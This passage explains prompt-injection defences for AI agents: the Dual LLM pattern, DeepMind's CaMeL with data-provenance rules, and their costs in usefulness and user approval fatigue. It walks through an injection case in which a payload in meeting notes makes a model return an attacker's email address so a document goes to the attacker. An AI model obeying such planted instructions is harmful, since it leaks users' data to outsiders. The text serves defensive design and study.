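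All of these reviewers check an agent that may already have read the payload. A stricter design never shows untrusted text to the model that decides what to do. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes splitting the agent into two models. The *privileged* model takes the user's request and can use tools but never reads emails or web pages. The *quarantined* model reads them but has no tools.

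Ordinary software passes material between the privileged and quarantined models. If the user wants a summary of an email, the privileged model asks the software to fetch the email and store it under a label. It then asks for the quarantined model to summarise the labelled email and for the software to display the result. The privileged model handles only the labels, so a payload in the email can't give it instructions. Willison nevertheless called the solution "pretty bad", because it makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use. An attacker can also still use the payload to corrupt the summary and try to deceive the user.

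Researchers at Google DeepMind later found another gap. Willison (2025) gives an example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks the assistant to send Bob a document he requested, and says that the document's name and Bob's email address are in the meeting notes. The privileged model makes a correct plan, but the quarantined model has to find the address, and a payload in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then carries out the steps the user wanted but sends the document to the attacker.

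DeepMind's system, CaMeL, closes this gap by tracking where each piece of data came from. The privileged model writes its plan as a short program. As the program runs, software records that the address came from the notes, which an outsider could have altered. A rule might allow emails only to recipients the user already trusts and require the user's approval for anyone else. Ordinary code applies the rule, so instructions in a payload can't create an exception.

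This protection can make an agent much less useful. *Agent-Sentry* tested CaMeL on the two public benchmarks and found that it stopped 99.3% of attacks but let only 31.0% of harmless runs through. CaMeL took 26.6 seconds per run, compared with 4.3 for the paper's own system. The paper promotes a rival design, but the 31.0% figure is plausible for tasks in which the agent has to take important details from untrusted files. A plan made in advance also works poorly when the next step depends on what the agent reads. According to *Agent-Sentry*, the developers of one of the benchmarks found that CaMeL completed none of that benchmark's open-ended tasks.

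Someone also has to write the rules and keep them up to date. When the rules don't settle a case, the user has to decide, and people soon stop reading approval requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of them. A strict system that requests approval too often may therefore leave the hardest decisions to a person who clicks "approve" without looking.
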